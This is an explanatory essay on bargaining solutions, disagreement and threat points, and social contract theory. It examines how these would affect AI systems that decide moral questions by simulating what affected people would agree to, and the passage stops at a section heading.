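# Bargaining power and threat points in agreement-based AI moral reasoning

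## What does it mean for an AI to reason morally by simulated agreement?

Agreement-based moral reasoning is a way of deciding whether an act is permissible by asking whether the people it affects would agree to it. Philosophers have long developed the idea as social contract theory, and psychologists have used it to explain how ordinary people judge right and wrong. Some researchers now propose designing AI systems that, when facing a moral choice, would work out what the affected people would agree to if they could bargain, and then act on the answer.

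Suppose an AI agent is helping with a research project and needs a file that a collaborator has protected on a shared drive, but nobody can reach the collaborator. An agent following a fixed rule about other people's property would leave the file alone. An agent that reasons by agreement would ask itself what the collaborator would say if asked. If opening the file would rescue the collaborator's own work and do no harm, the collaborator would probably say yes. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on cases of this kind in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*.

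### Why agreement appeals to AI designers

The people who live with AI systems have different goals and values, so a developer who builds in one moral theory imposes it on everyone else. Levine and colleagues call this the problem of domination. They see agreement as the way to avoid it, because people who disagree about a great deal can still endorse the same terms if they reach them through a fair process. They define a contract as an arrangement that self-interested agents join freely because each expects to do better in it than with their best alternative. They rule out deception, manipulation and coercion.

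A machine in a shared home may have to decide whether to pass on private information, or whose needs to put first. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) argue in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* that the legitimacy of such a decision depends both on its outcome and on whether it can be justified to everyone involved.

What people would agree to can differ from what does the most good. *Resource-rational contractualism*, a paper by Levine, Chater and colleagues on human moral thinking, gives the example of a rich baker with bread to spare and a poor customer who badly needs both bread and money. To maximise total welfare, the baker would give the bread away, perhaps with some cash. If the two bargained, the customer would pay at least something. Designers who worry about machines sacrificing some people for a greater total have a reason to like the bargaining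 approach, since nobody would agree to be sacrificed. But the customer gets the bread only by having something to offer for it. Levine and colleagues add that some people have little or no bargaining power, and that many of us think those people still have basic rights.

### Two families of contract theory

Philosophers sort these theories into two families with confusingly similar names. Contractarianism descends from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, and its best-known modern version is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Its parties pursue their own interests and accept moral rules because each of them does better with the rules than without. In Gauthier's version, they bargain over the rules knowing who they are and what they own. Any such theory needs what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* calls a "no agreement position",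 the situation everyone returns to if talks fail. For Hobbes, that situation is close to war. Gauthier makes it milder by barring people from using any advantage they gained by making others worse off, but each party still bargains from their own starting position.

Contractualism descends from Immanuel Kant, and its leading modern figures are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. It starts from the equal moral standing of persons, so each person must be able to justify the terms to the others. Rawls has the parties choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they will occupy. Scanlon lets them keep that knowledge and counts an act as wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, contractarians and contractualists both want to justify themselves to others,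 but for different reasons. Contractarians offer justifications because they help to get other people's cooperation. For contractualists, wanting to justify oneself is part of being a moral agent.

Psychologists in this area often deliberately use one word for both families. In a footnote to *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues use "contractualist" broadly, for any theory that derives permissibility from some form of agreement. This is convenient for a psychologist who wants to show that agreement matters to people at all. It is riskier in the design of a machine, because the two families can imply different treatment of a party in a weak position. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, for instance, build on Scanlon and treat a simulated negotiation as a close counterpart of his test. Whether the negotiation can substitute for the test depends on what goes into the simulation.

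### Virtual bargaining and the man with the blue paint

The simulation is called virtual bargaining. Misyak and Chater (2014) introduced it in *Virtual bargaining* to explain how people coordinate in games when they cannot talk. Suppose two players earn something only if they pick the same option. One option pays 10 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other pays 5 to each. Misyak and Chater expect the players to choose the equal split, even though its total is smaller, because both can see that the second player would never accept the other deal in open talks. Each player then acts on the agreement they would have made.

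On this theory, the value of a deal depends on how much each side gains compared with no agreement. Misyak and Chater also presume that whatever influences real bargaining will tend to influence imagined bargaining. That is harmless enough in a simple coordination game, but it calls for caution in a theory of morality, because real bargaining partly depends on who can do without a deal.

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to moral judgment. In its story, a wealthy stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the neighbour's house blue. Hank can take the money and do it, or he can refuse, which leaves everything as it was. The ordinary rule is not to interfere with other people's houses, but the neighbour might be happy to have the house painted in return for a good share of a million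 dollars.

In the first study, each of 360 online participants saw either one offer between $100 and $1 million or a version in which the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son. They then judged ten requests, from painting the neighbour's mailbox to demolishing the house. For each, they said whether it would be morally acceptable for Hank to go along and how much he would owe the neighbour if he did. A separate group of 100 people estimated the smallest sum for which an owner would agree to each kind of damage. If people judge by imagined agreement, approval should rise with the stranger's offer and fall with the sum the owner would want. The study found both effects, neither of which is predicted by a strict ban on interfering with property.

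The answers about payment bear more directly on bargaining power. Many participants thought Hank should hand over half the money, whatever the damage. Others named a sum that varied with the compensation an owner would want, or the whole offer if it was too small to cover the harm. Levine and colleagues had predicted the even split. They reasoned that the neighbour may have real bargaining power, since the deal should not go through without the neighbour's agreement, and can therefore ask for more than the price of repainting.

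A second study tested whether participants were just being kind to the neighbour or trying to do as much good as possible with the money. In this version, Hank can paint the house of a stranger called Steve, and he has also read about Carol, whose house somebody repainted by mistake. Participants moved by general concern for others would have as much reason to pay Carol as Steve, and those who wanted to do the most good would give the money to charity. Of 163 participants, 42.3 percent said Hank should accept the offer and pay Steve alone, 1.8 percent chose charity, and nobody chose to pay Carol alone.

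In the last experiment, the neighbour was either reasonable and likely to agree, or unreasonable and likely to refuse even a deal that left him better off. The first run was inconclusive, but in a repeat with 582 participants, clearly more people favoured taking the money and sharing it when the neighbour was reasonable. Participants apparently imagined bargaining with the neighbour as described, rather than with an idealised version of him.

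Many people did not reason this way about Hank. In the first study, 59.7 percent rejected every request they saw, and in the second, 41.7 percent said he should refuse. Levine and colleagues therefore claim only that people sometimes use imagined agreement to decide when to break a rule.

The more important limit for studying leverage is that Hank and his neighbour have nearly equal bargaining power. If the stranger leaves, both are as well off as they were that morning. The one exception is the threat to Hank's son, where a ruthless neighbour could in theory demand everything Hank owns for the use of a mailbox. A large majority of participants thought Hank could acceptably go ahead in that case, but the analysis of payments excluded it because there was no cash offer against which to measure a share. In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman likewise criticise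 most earlier research on agreement-based judgment for focusing on relationships in which neither party has a particular advantage.

### From human judgment to AI design

Simulating a negotiation takes time and information, even for a machine, and most moral choices do not justify the effort. Resource-rational contractualism (RRC) addresses this problem. As a theory of human thinking, it holds that real negotiation among everyone affected is the ideal, and that people approximate it in ways that take less effort, such as imagining the negotiation or following a rule that reflects past agreements. Levine and colleagues extended RRC to AI in 2025. Their system would choose among similar tools by trading accuracy against effort, so it might follow a rule in a routine case and simulate a bargain when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. Chater (2023) had already argued in *How could we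 make a social robot?* that a genuinely social robot would need virtual bargaining, and the paper about Hank ends by suggesting that contractualist methods could give AI systems a flexibility that fixed rules lack. Levine and colleagues suggest defining the ideal agreement with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula that measures each party's gain from a baseline without cooperation.

### The student and the professor

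An example shows that this baseline matters a great deal. Le Pargneux and Cushman adapted it from Bruner and O'Connor's *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (2016). A graduate student and her adviser, a tenured professor, have written a paper together. One of them must now submit it to a journal, which means proofreading, formatting, checking the references and filling in forms. They have worked equally hard and share first authorship, so their contributions to the paper don't settle who should do this. Quick publication could greatly improve the student's chances of finding a post. The professor publishes several papers a year and hardly cares when this one appears.

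If they cannot agree, the paper goes unpublished, and what each of them gets in that case is called the disagreement point, or threat point. The student would have to search for a job without the paper, while the professor would have a slightly shorter list of publications. A party's stakes are how much it stands to gain from agreement or lose without it, so the student's stakes are high and the professor's are low. An outside option is the best alternative available to a party that walks away. If the student had a second strong paper ready to submit, she would have a decent outside option, and losing this paper would hurt her less.

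Stakes and outside options are easy to confuse because both affect how bad it is to end up without a deal. Le Pargneux and Cushman treat them as separate sources of power in their experiments but note that the same formal model covers both, with unequal payoffs at the disagreement point. They dropped the phrase "outside options" from an earlier draft because it suggests alternatives and obscures the role of stakes.

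Bargaining power, or leverage, is a party's ability to get better terms because it would lose less than the other party if they failed to agree. The professor can say, and mean, that the paper will have to wait until the student finds time for the forms. The student can say the same to the professor, but they both know that waiting would do her too much harm.

The example would work equally well with two graduate students, as long as one of them needed the paper more. In universities, though, the lower-ranked partner tends to need it more. *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, an LSE essay on this research, notes that a failed collaboration typically does an established academic little or no harm, while a student's whole career may depend on a single project. In Bruner and O'Connor's models of bargaining within such a hierarchy, the less powerful partner can get a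 worse deal.

An AI system could try to settle the matter by simulating an agreement between the two. If the professor values the paper even slightly more than an afternoon of paperwork, either arrangement leaves both people better off than having no paper, so mutual benefit cannot decide which to choose. In a real negotiation, the student might well end up doing the paperwork because she needs the paper and the professor does not, and a faithful simulation would give the same result.

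This result has some merit. Le Pargneux and Cushman imagine a mentor who reasons that the student should fairly handle the tedious part because she has more to gain from quick publication. That sounds like a decent principle about matching effort to benefit, and the student might accept it. But her benefit is so large partly because her position without the paper is so poor. Le Pargneux and Cushman find it puzzling that someone who is already worse off should lose out further for that reason, and they point out that nobody expects the poor to pay more tax than the rich for being less powerful.

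The same reasoning extends to cases with higher stakes than an afternoon's typing. A worker with no better option who takes a job with very low pay and very bad conditions is still better off than without it. Levine and colleagues concede that, on the most straightforward application of an agreement-based view, nothing is wrong with this arrangement, although many people think something is. Anyone who builds a machine to act on what people would agree to has to take a position on such cases, if only by choosing the baseline from which the machine measures each person's gains. The student's case raises the mildest form of the issue, which is whether she should do the work because she needs the paper more.

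## How does the disagreement point decide who gets what?

Resource-rational contractualism takes its formula for an ideal agreement from economics. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can benefit from working together in more than one way and must agree on one. He assumed that both are rational, know each other's preferences and are "equal in bargaining skill".

Each person in Nash's model has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Higher numbers go with outcomes the person prefers, and an even chance of two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs. Write u₁ and u₂ for the parties' utilities under some agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. Among the agreements that leave neither party below its disagreement utility, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

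(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

The score is the product of the two parties' gains, so an agreement that leaves one party with almost no gain scores badly even if the other gains a lot.

### Dividing 100 dollars

Suppose two parties can have 100 dollars if they agree on how to divide it. Both value money linearly, meaning that the ninetieth dollar is worth as much to them as the first. If party 1 gets x, party 2 gets 100 − x, and the product is (x − d₁)(100 − x − d₂). It is largest at

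x = (100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

If neither party gets anything without a deal, d = (0, 0) and they split the money 50/50. If party 1 would have 40 dollars anyway, d = (40, 0) and the split is 70/30. At 70/30, each party is 30 dollars better off than without a deal, and the product of their gains is 900. An even split would give party 1 a gain of only 10 dollars and party 2 a gain of 50, for a product of 500.

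Another way to write the formula is x = d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2. Each party first gets its disagreement payoff, and the two then split the rest equally. Nash points out that when utility is linear in money, both bargainers make the same money profit. In the 70/30 split, the profits are equal when measured from the disagreement point, but measured from zero, party 1 gets more than twice as much as party 2. Each extra dollar that party 1 could have without a deal moves 50 cents of the 100 dollars from party 2 to party 1.

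The split is also 70/30 if party 1 has no alternative but party 2 would lose 40 dollars should the talks fail, so that d = (0, −40). Now suppose the student would lose 50 if the paper went unpublished, the professor would lose 5, and submitting it costs whoever does the job 4. If the student submits it, the gains are 46 for her and 5 for the professor, with a product of 230. If the professor submits it, the gains are 50 and 1, with a product of 50, so the Nash solution gives the job to the student. Let x be the student's loss, y the professor's loss and C the cost of the work, following the notation Le Pargneux and Cushman use for such cases. Then (x − C)y is larger than x(y − C) whenever x is larger than y, so if the work costs both the same, the person who needs the paper more does the work.

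### The axioms behind the formula

Nash did not choose the product because it looked fair. He wrote down conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four:

- Pareto optimality: no other available agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other.
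- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of one party's utility numbers does not change the actual agreement.
- Contraction independence: if the parties would choose some agreement and other options then disappear, they still choose it.

The proof begins by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would produce a larger product. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a bigger, symmetrical set in which (1, 1) is the best equal point. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution for the bigger set, and contraction independence makes it the solution for the original set too.

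The axioms sound even-handed, and they still lead to a 70/30 split. With d = (40, 0), party 1 will refuse anything under 40, so the parties are bargaining over only 60 dollars. If we measure party 1's payoff from 40 instead of 0, the problem is symmetrical and each party should gain 30. On the original scale, party 1 gets 70 dollars. The axioms contain no term for power or rank, and party 1's advantage enters when 40 becomes the new zero.

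### Would a different formula help?

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed an alternative to Nash's solution, using different axioms that also lead to a unique solution. They objected to contraction independence because it allows the best outcome a party could hope for to shrink without affecting the agreement. Their solution uses each party's aspiration payoff, the most it could get from a deal that the other would still accept. Both parties receive the same fraction of their possible gain, measured from the disagreement point to the aspiration payoff. For two parties, Gauthier's bargaining rule gives the same answer. With d = (40, 0), party 1 could hope for 100 and party 2 for 60, so each could gain 60. Equal fractions therefore mean equal gains here, and the split is 70/30.

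The equal-gains solution, which economists call egalitarian, gives both parties the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. Here x − 40 must equal 100 − x, so party 1 again gets 70.

The three solutions do differ in other versions of the case. The table gives party 1's dollars first.

| Version | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = (0, 0) | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
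| d = (40, 0) | 70/30 | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| d = (0, 0), and party 2 may not receive more than 50 | 50/50 | 67/33 | 50/50 |
| d = (0, 0), and each dollar counts double for party 2 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 67/33 |
| d = (0, 0), and party 2's utility is the square root of money | 67/33 | 62/38 | depends on the units |

The formulas agree on the second row because they share four properties: each disregards deals that one party would refuse, wastes nothing, treats interchangeable parties alike and does not depend on where each party's scale starts. Any solution with these properties gives 70/30, so a designer who swaps one of these formulas for another does not reduce party 1's advantage.

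The pattern also holds when payoffs are not linear in money. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, examined what happens when one party's disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. According to Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, the result was that this party never loses under any of the three solutions. With three or more parties, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions sometimes let another party gain as well. Under equal gains, the others all lose the same amount. If three people divide 100 dollars and one of them would have 30 without an agreement, that person gets about 53 and the others about 23 each, instead of 33 each.

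The well-known utilitarian rule maximises the sum of utilities, so its answer is independent of the disagreement point d, as Kıbrıs notes. But it can leave a party worse off than with no deal, and that party would not agree. It also gives no guidance in the divide-100 case, since every division adds up to 100. Allowing only divisions that both parties would accept addresses the first problem, but it makes the disagreement point matter again, because party 1 must then get at least 40 dollars.

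### Need can weaken a party with the same fallback

Party 2 can get less than party 1 even when both would get nothing without a deal. Suppose party 2 is poor, so the first few dollars matter most, and its utility is the square root of the money it receives. Party 2 would then value 25 dollars for certain as much as a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing, because the square root of 25 is half the square root of 100. Party 1, whose utility is still linear, would want 50 dollars for certain in place of the same coin toss.

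The Nash product is now x√(100 − x), which peaks when party 1 gets about 67 dollars and party 2 about 33. The even split does not maximize the product, because moving one dollar from party 2 to party 1 would raise party 1's gain by 2 percent and lower party 2's by only about 1 percent. The product keeps rising as more dollars move, until another dollar would change both gains by the same percentage.

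Kıbrıs uses the same curves in an example of a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. The country with the square-root utility gets a third of the range under Nash's rule and 38 percent under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. He also reports a general result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under either rule, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

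A timid temperament can produce a curve like this and reduce even a rich bargainer's share, but poverty is enough to produce it. If the same person, whose utility is the square root of total wealth, had 10,000 dollars in savings, the curve would be almost straight over a range of 100 dollars, and they would get within a few cents of 50 dollars. With no savings, they get 33. Setting both disagreement payoffs to zero therefore doesn't make the bargain equal, because being poor can cost party 2 a third of what it would otherwise receive.

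People can protect themselves by hiding how much they need the money. If party 2 claims to value money linearly and the other side believes it, the split returns to 50/50. Kıbrıs cites Crawford and Varian's result that under Nash's rule each party does best to appear as unafraid of risk as possible, whatever the other does, and that parties dividing a single good end up with equal shares. An AI system that inferred people's preferences from their behaviour, instead of asking, would make this need harder to hide. The better the system understood party 2's situation, the closer party 2's share would come to 33.

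### Ten tokens and the missing common scale

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues describe two players who divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first player and $2 to the second. If the first player gets t tokens, the Nash product is t × 2(10 − t). The factor of 2 doesn't change which t maximizes the product, so each player gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second.

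Nash's theory is scale invariant because a person's utility numbers represent only how that person ranks outcomes and gambles. Doubling all of them leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so they can't be used to compare how much two people gain. In Nash's example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but this doesn't mean that Bill did better.

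But Levine and colleagues also write that when one person needs more of a good to get the same benefit, as a large person needs more calories than a small one, the Nash solution gives that person more. This is not true in general. In the token example, the first player needs two tokens to get the $2 that the second player gets from one, yet each receives five tokens.

The claim can be true for a different reason. Suppose two people share 100 portions of food. The smaller one is full after 30, while the larger one could benefit from all 100. The Nash solution gives them 30 and 70. The larger person gets more because the smaller one has stopped benefiting, and would still get 70 if each portion did them half as much good. With the square-root curve, the needier party gets less. The split depends on how quickly each person's benefit tails off compared with the other's, not on how large the benefit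 is overall.

The equal-gains solution would behave as Levine and colleagues describe, giving the first player 6⅔ tokens and the second 3⅓ so that each gains about $6.67. But it requires comparing different people's gains on a common scale. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a basic divide in bargaining theory over what utilities mean. In some solutions, including Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, utilities are numbers with no concrete meaning of their own, while in others, including equal gains, they measure something real, such as willingness to pay.

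Bossert defends such comparisons on practical grounds. Arbitrators often argue that one group's loss is less serious than another's, and it would be odd to forbid this in theory. That seems right, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of scale. In the square-root case, if each party's utility for the full 100 dollars counts as 1, equal gains leaves party 2 with 38 dollars. If party 1's dollars are compared directly with the square root of party 2's dollars, party 2 gets about 90. Even with a sound common scale, equal gains splits the money 70/30 in party 1's favor when party 1 has 40 dollars to fall back on.

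Because the Nash solution is scale invariant, it would not change if everything in the dispute, including the tedium of the forms, mattered ten times as much to the student. Her high stakes hurt her because the paper matters far more to her than to the professor, while both find the forms about equally unpleasant. The chore therefore takes a smaller fraction of her gain than of the professor's, so she does it.

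### Threats a party chooses to make

So far the disagreement point has been a fact about the parties' circumstances. In Nash's 1950 paper, neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations where they can threaten each other.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model in which each party commits itself, before the talks, to what it will do if the talks fail. Those two commitments fix the disagreement point, and the parties bargain from there.

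With d = (0, 0), the parties again split the 100 dollars evenly. Party 1 then threatens to do something that would cost it 5 dollars and cost party 2 25 dollars. The disagreement point becomes (−5, −25), and party 1's share rises from 50 to (100 − 5 + 25)/2 = 60 dollars, without party 1 having to carry out the threat. The extra 10 dollars are half the difference between the harm to party 2 and the cost to party 1. A threat that would hurt both parties equally leaves the split unchanged, and one that would hurt party 1 more than party 2 reduces party 1's share.

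Party 2 may have a threat too. If it can make party 1 lose 15 while losing 5 itself, and both parties would carry out their threats, the disagreement point is (−20, −30) and the split is 55/45. The shares depend only on the difference between d₁ and d₂, so one party's gain from a threat is the other's loss. Nash proved that this contest has an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

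In this model, the ability to do harm cheaply is worth money. But party 2 may doubt the threat, because once talks have failed, party 1 would be paying 5 dollars to hurt party 2 for no return. If party 2 is sure that party 1 is bluffing, the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Binmore and colleagues stress that the model makes sense only if the parties can commit themselves to their threats, and they share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can.

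A machine that simulates a negotiation faces this problem too. If it predicts that an angry neighbour would retaliate after failed talks and uses that prediction as the disagreement point, the neighbour gets better terms for being vindictive. The designer could exclude such acts from the baseline, as a ban on coercion would suggest. That would restore the 50/50 split in this example but wouldn't change the 70/30 split, in which party 1 threatens nobody and simply has 40 dollars.

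### An outside option may change nothing

Even those 40 dollars don't always belong in the formula. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) found that when the parties take turns making offers, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided that one chooses the proper disagreement point.

Suppose party 1 proposes a division of the 100 dollars. Party 2 can accept it, or refuse and make a counter-offer after a short delay, and the two keep alternating until one accepts. A dollar received in the next round is worth only δ dollars now, where δ is a little less than 1. Let v be the proposer's share. A party that refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δv to it today. The proposer therefore has to offer δv and keeps 100 − δv. Since this must equal v, v is 100/(1 + δ). With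 δ = 0.9 the split is about 53/47, and with δ = 0.99 it is almost even.

If party 1 can refuse an offer, leave the talks for good and collect 40 dollars elsewhere, the deal doesn't change. Party 1 gets about 50 by staying, so it would never leave for 40, and party 2 has no reason to pay it to stay. If the option is worth 60, party 1 would leave unless it got at least that much, so party 2 offers 60 and keeps 40, which is better than nothing. A designer who entered these options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash formula would get 70/30 instead of 50/50 in the first case, and 80/20 instead of 60/40 in the second.

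The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, which credits a formal version of this result to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, explains the discrepancy by separating three ways in which people can fail to agree:

- A party may walk out and take its best alternative. That alternative matters only if it is better than what the party would get by bargaining.
- Some outside event may end the talks. If this risk is the main reason to settle, the disagreement point is whatever each party would have after the breakdown.
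- The talks may simply drag on. If the cost of delay is the main reason to settle, the disagreement point is what each party receives in the meantime. In a wage dispute, that means the parties' incomes during the strike.

So party 1 gets 70 dollars if it would have 40 after an accidental breakdown, but it gets nothing extra if it can collect that 40 only by walking out. In one intermediate case, both parties discount delay at the same rate and breakdowns also happen at that rate. The correct entry for party 1 in the disagreement point is then 20 dollars, and the split is 60/40.

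Patience also gives a party leverage. When the gaps between offers are very short and the value of a deal falls twice as fast for party 2 as for party 1, party 1 gets two thirds of the money, even if neither has an alternative to the deal. The student who has to publish before she applies for jobs is in party 2's position.

Some experimental evidence supports the outside-option result. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared the result's predictions with those of the older method, which enters outside options as disagreement payoffs, and found that the newer predictions performed well by comparison. In a review of the textbook *Bargaining and Markets*, Binmore (1991) wrote that the older method is "seldom appropriate".

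But the result depends on the bargaining rules. If a party can walk out right after the other side refuses its offer, for example when it makes a final offer by telephone, there are several possible outcomes, and in some of them the other side takes the ultimatum seriously. Binmore and colleagues were also worried that Harsanyi and Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model.

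The moral psychologists mostly follow the older method. Levine and colleagues describe the weaker party as the one with poor "outside options", and say that management gets better terms when it can easily hire other workers. In the alternating-offers model, by contrast, the other workers affect the terms only if hiring them would be better for management than the deal it would otherwise reach. Le Pargneux and Cushman also use the value of each party's best alternative as its disagreement payoff. This method may accurately describe how people judge such cases. But an AI system that used it to work out what the parties would agree to could give the stronger party more than it would get in real talks.

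Better economics can correct that error, but it only improves the forecast of how negotiations end. Kıbrıs notes that one can read a bargaining rule either as such a description or as advice from an arbitrator. Binmore insists that Nash meant the former and never intended to design a fair arbitration scheme. The survey he wrote with Osborne and Rubinstein treats the justice of an agreement as outside the theory's main concern.

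A designer who uses the formula for moral decisions therefore has to choose the disagreement point on other grounds, and that choice can determine the outcome. If the designer decides that the student's weaker position should not count against her and enters the same loss for her and the professor, the Nash solution changes from giving her the forms to tossing a coin.

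## Why did critics say that Hobbes's and Gauthier's contracts reward the strong?

Philosophers disagreed about the starting point of a contract long before Nash formalized it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes started from life without government, where he argued that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer, but even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has much the same reason to fear a fight and to want peace. In Nash's terms, d₁ and d₂ are about equal, and so are the shares.

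In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) traced this way of thinking to the Greek Sophists. This view treats justice as a compromise between people who would force their will on each other if they could, but are too evenly matched to try. Such a pact is stable only while the balance of power lasts.

Rawls cites a text by the historian Thucydides that describes a case without that balance. In 416 BC, Athens sent a fleet to the small island of Melos and demanded that it submit. When the Melians appealed to justice, the Athenians answered that questions of justice arise only between equals in power. The Melians held out, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

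A bargaining formula is less brutal, but it also favours the stronger side. Suppose a fight over the 100 dollars would leave the stronger party with 60 and the weaker with nothing, and would destroy the rest. The disagreement point is then (60, 0), and the formula gives an 80/20 split. If the stronger party could take all 100, it would have no reason to bargain. Hobbes's contractors get equal terms because they are equally dangerous, and they would lose those terms if some became more dangerous than others.

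A very bad disagreement point is a problem even between equals. Hobbes thought life without government was so miserable that people would do well to give up the right to judge their own disputes and submit to a sovereign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism concludes that a contract can justify totalitarian rule if the starting point is bad enough.

Contract theories normally forbid force during negotiations. The same entry gives a practical reason: if one side may use violence, the other is no safer with a contract than without one. But the ban does not protect people who accept bad terms to escape poverty, even though doing so differs little from giving in to a threat of violence.

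### The pianist and the trumpeter

R. B. Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a moral problem, in a 1954 lecture at Cambridge. Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, who can hear each other through the wall. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and they need a fair way to divide the evenings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) scores each man's preferences from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best.

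| Outcome | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Luke hates it when both play and would prefer silence. Matthew also dislikes the din, but he dislikes silence more. If they fail to agree and both play every evening, that is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's. Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays.

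Braithwaite reached this result by building on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa, as Suppes (1958) explains in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. The scheme first treats the dispute as a pure contest, in which each man tries to come out as far ahead of the other as he can. It then keeps the resulting relative advantage and moves both men to the best outcome consistent with it. This requires a common scale for their preferences, which Braithwaite derived from the geometry of a parabola. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that two quarrelling neighbours would find the geometry persuasive.

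Other formulas also give Matthew more evenings than Luke. If both men play when they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives Matthew about 40 of the 43 evenings, and the rule that Gauthier later proposed gives him about 27. The threat of noise explains only part of his advantage. If they both stayed silent instead, which suits Luke better, Nash's formula would still give Matthew about 30 evenings and Gauthier's about 24, because Luke minds listening to Matthew less than Matthew minds listening to Luke.

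Rawls attacked Braithwaite's result in a long footnote, writing that "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He observed that the threat advantage would pass to Luke if the two men's tastes were reversed. He then imagined Matthew as a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke as a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew now has everything he wants without an agreement, so Luke has nothing to offer him. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes.

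The drummer gets every evening because the noise doesn't bother him, which seems a poor reason for Luke to get none. He doesn't have to threaten anyone, or even be unfriendly, to get this result.

Rawls objected that Braithwaite took the men's tastes and positions as given, and he thought that nobody could explain fairness from that starting point. He did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how rational egoists might behave. In Rawls's own account, the parties commit themselves to general principles for judging complaints before they know which cases those principles will decide. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls extends the objection, writing that political power, wealth and native endowments are not a basis for political justice.

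Suppes was more sympathetic to Braithwaite. When he described the two musicians to another philosopher, the man laughed at the absurdity of the calculations. Suppes thought a dispute between a labour union and a corporation would have seemed less absurd. He has a point, since people expect a wage settlement to reflect what a strike would cost each side, though they may still doubt that the settlement is just.

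### Gauthier's bargaining rule

David Gauthier kept the bargaining but tried to fix its starting point. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) explains that he did not follow Rawls because Rawls's parties know nothing that sets them apart from each other, so they have no basis for bargaining and one of them could choose for all. Gauthier wanted principles for people who know their own circumstances, abilities and concerns, and who have to adjust their choices to one another.

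This approach is attractive because it could explain why anyone should be moral. In *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, Moore describes self-interest as an unproblematic motive. If moral rules further our interests, it is not hard to say why we would follow them.

In *Morals by Agreement*, each party starts from an initial bargaining position, which is Gauthier's term for the disagreement point. Each then claims its aspiration payoff, the same figure that Kalai and Smorodinsky use. The claims usually add up to more than there is, so the parties have to back down. Gauthier measures how far each one does so by its relative concession:

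(claim − share) / (claim − initial position).

A party's relative concession ranges from 0, if it receives its whole claim, to 1, if it gains nothing from the deal. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Gauthier reasons that bargainers compare their concessions, and that each will accept one that looks reasonable beside the other's.

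With d = (40, 0), party 1 claims all 100 dollars and party 2 claims 60.

| Split | Party 1's concession | Party 2's concession |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 60/40 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 70/30 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 80/20 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A 70/30 split makes the larger of the two concessions as small as possible. By this measure, party 1 would concede far too much in an even split, giving up five sixths of its possible gain while party 2 gave up one sixth.

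### Masters, slaves and the Lockean proviso

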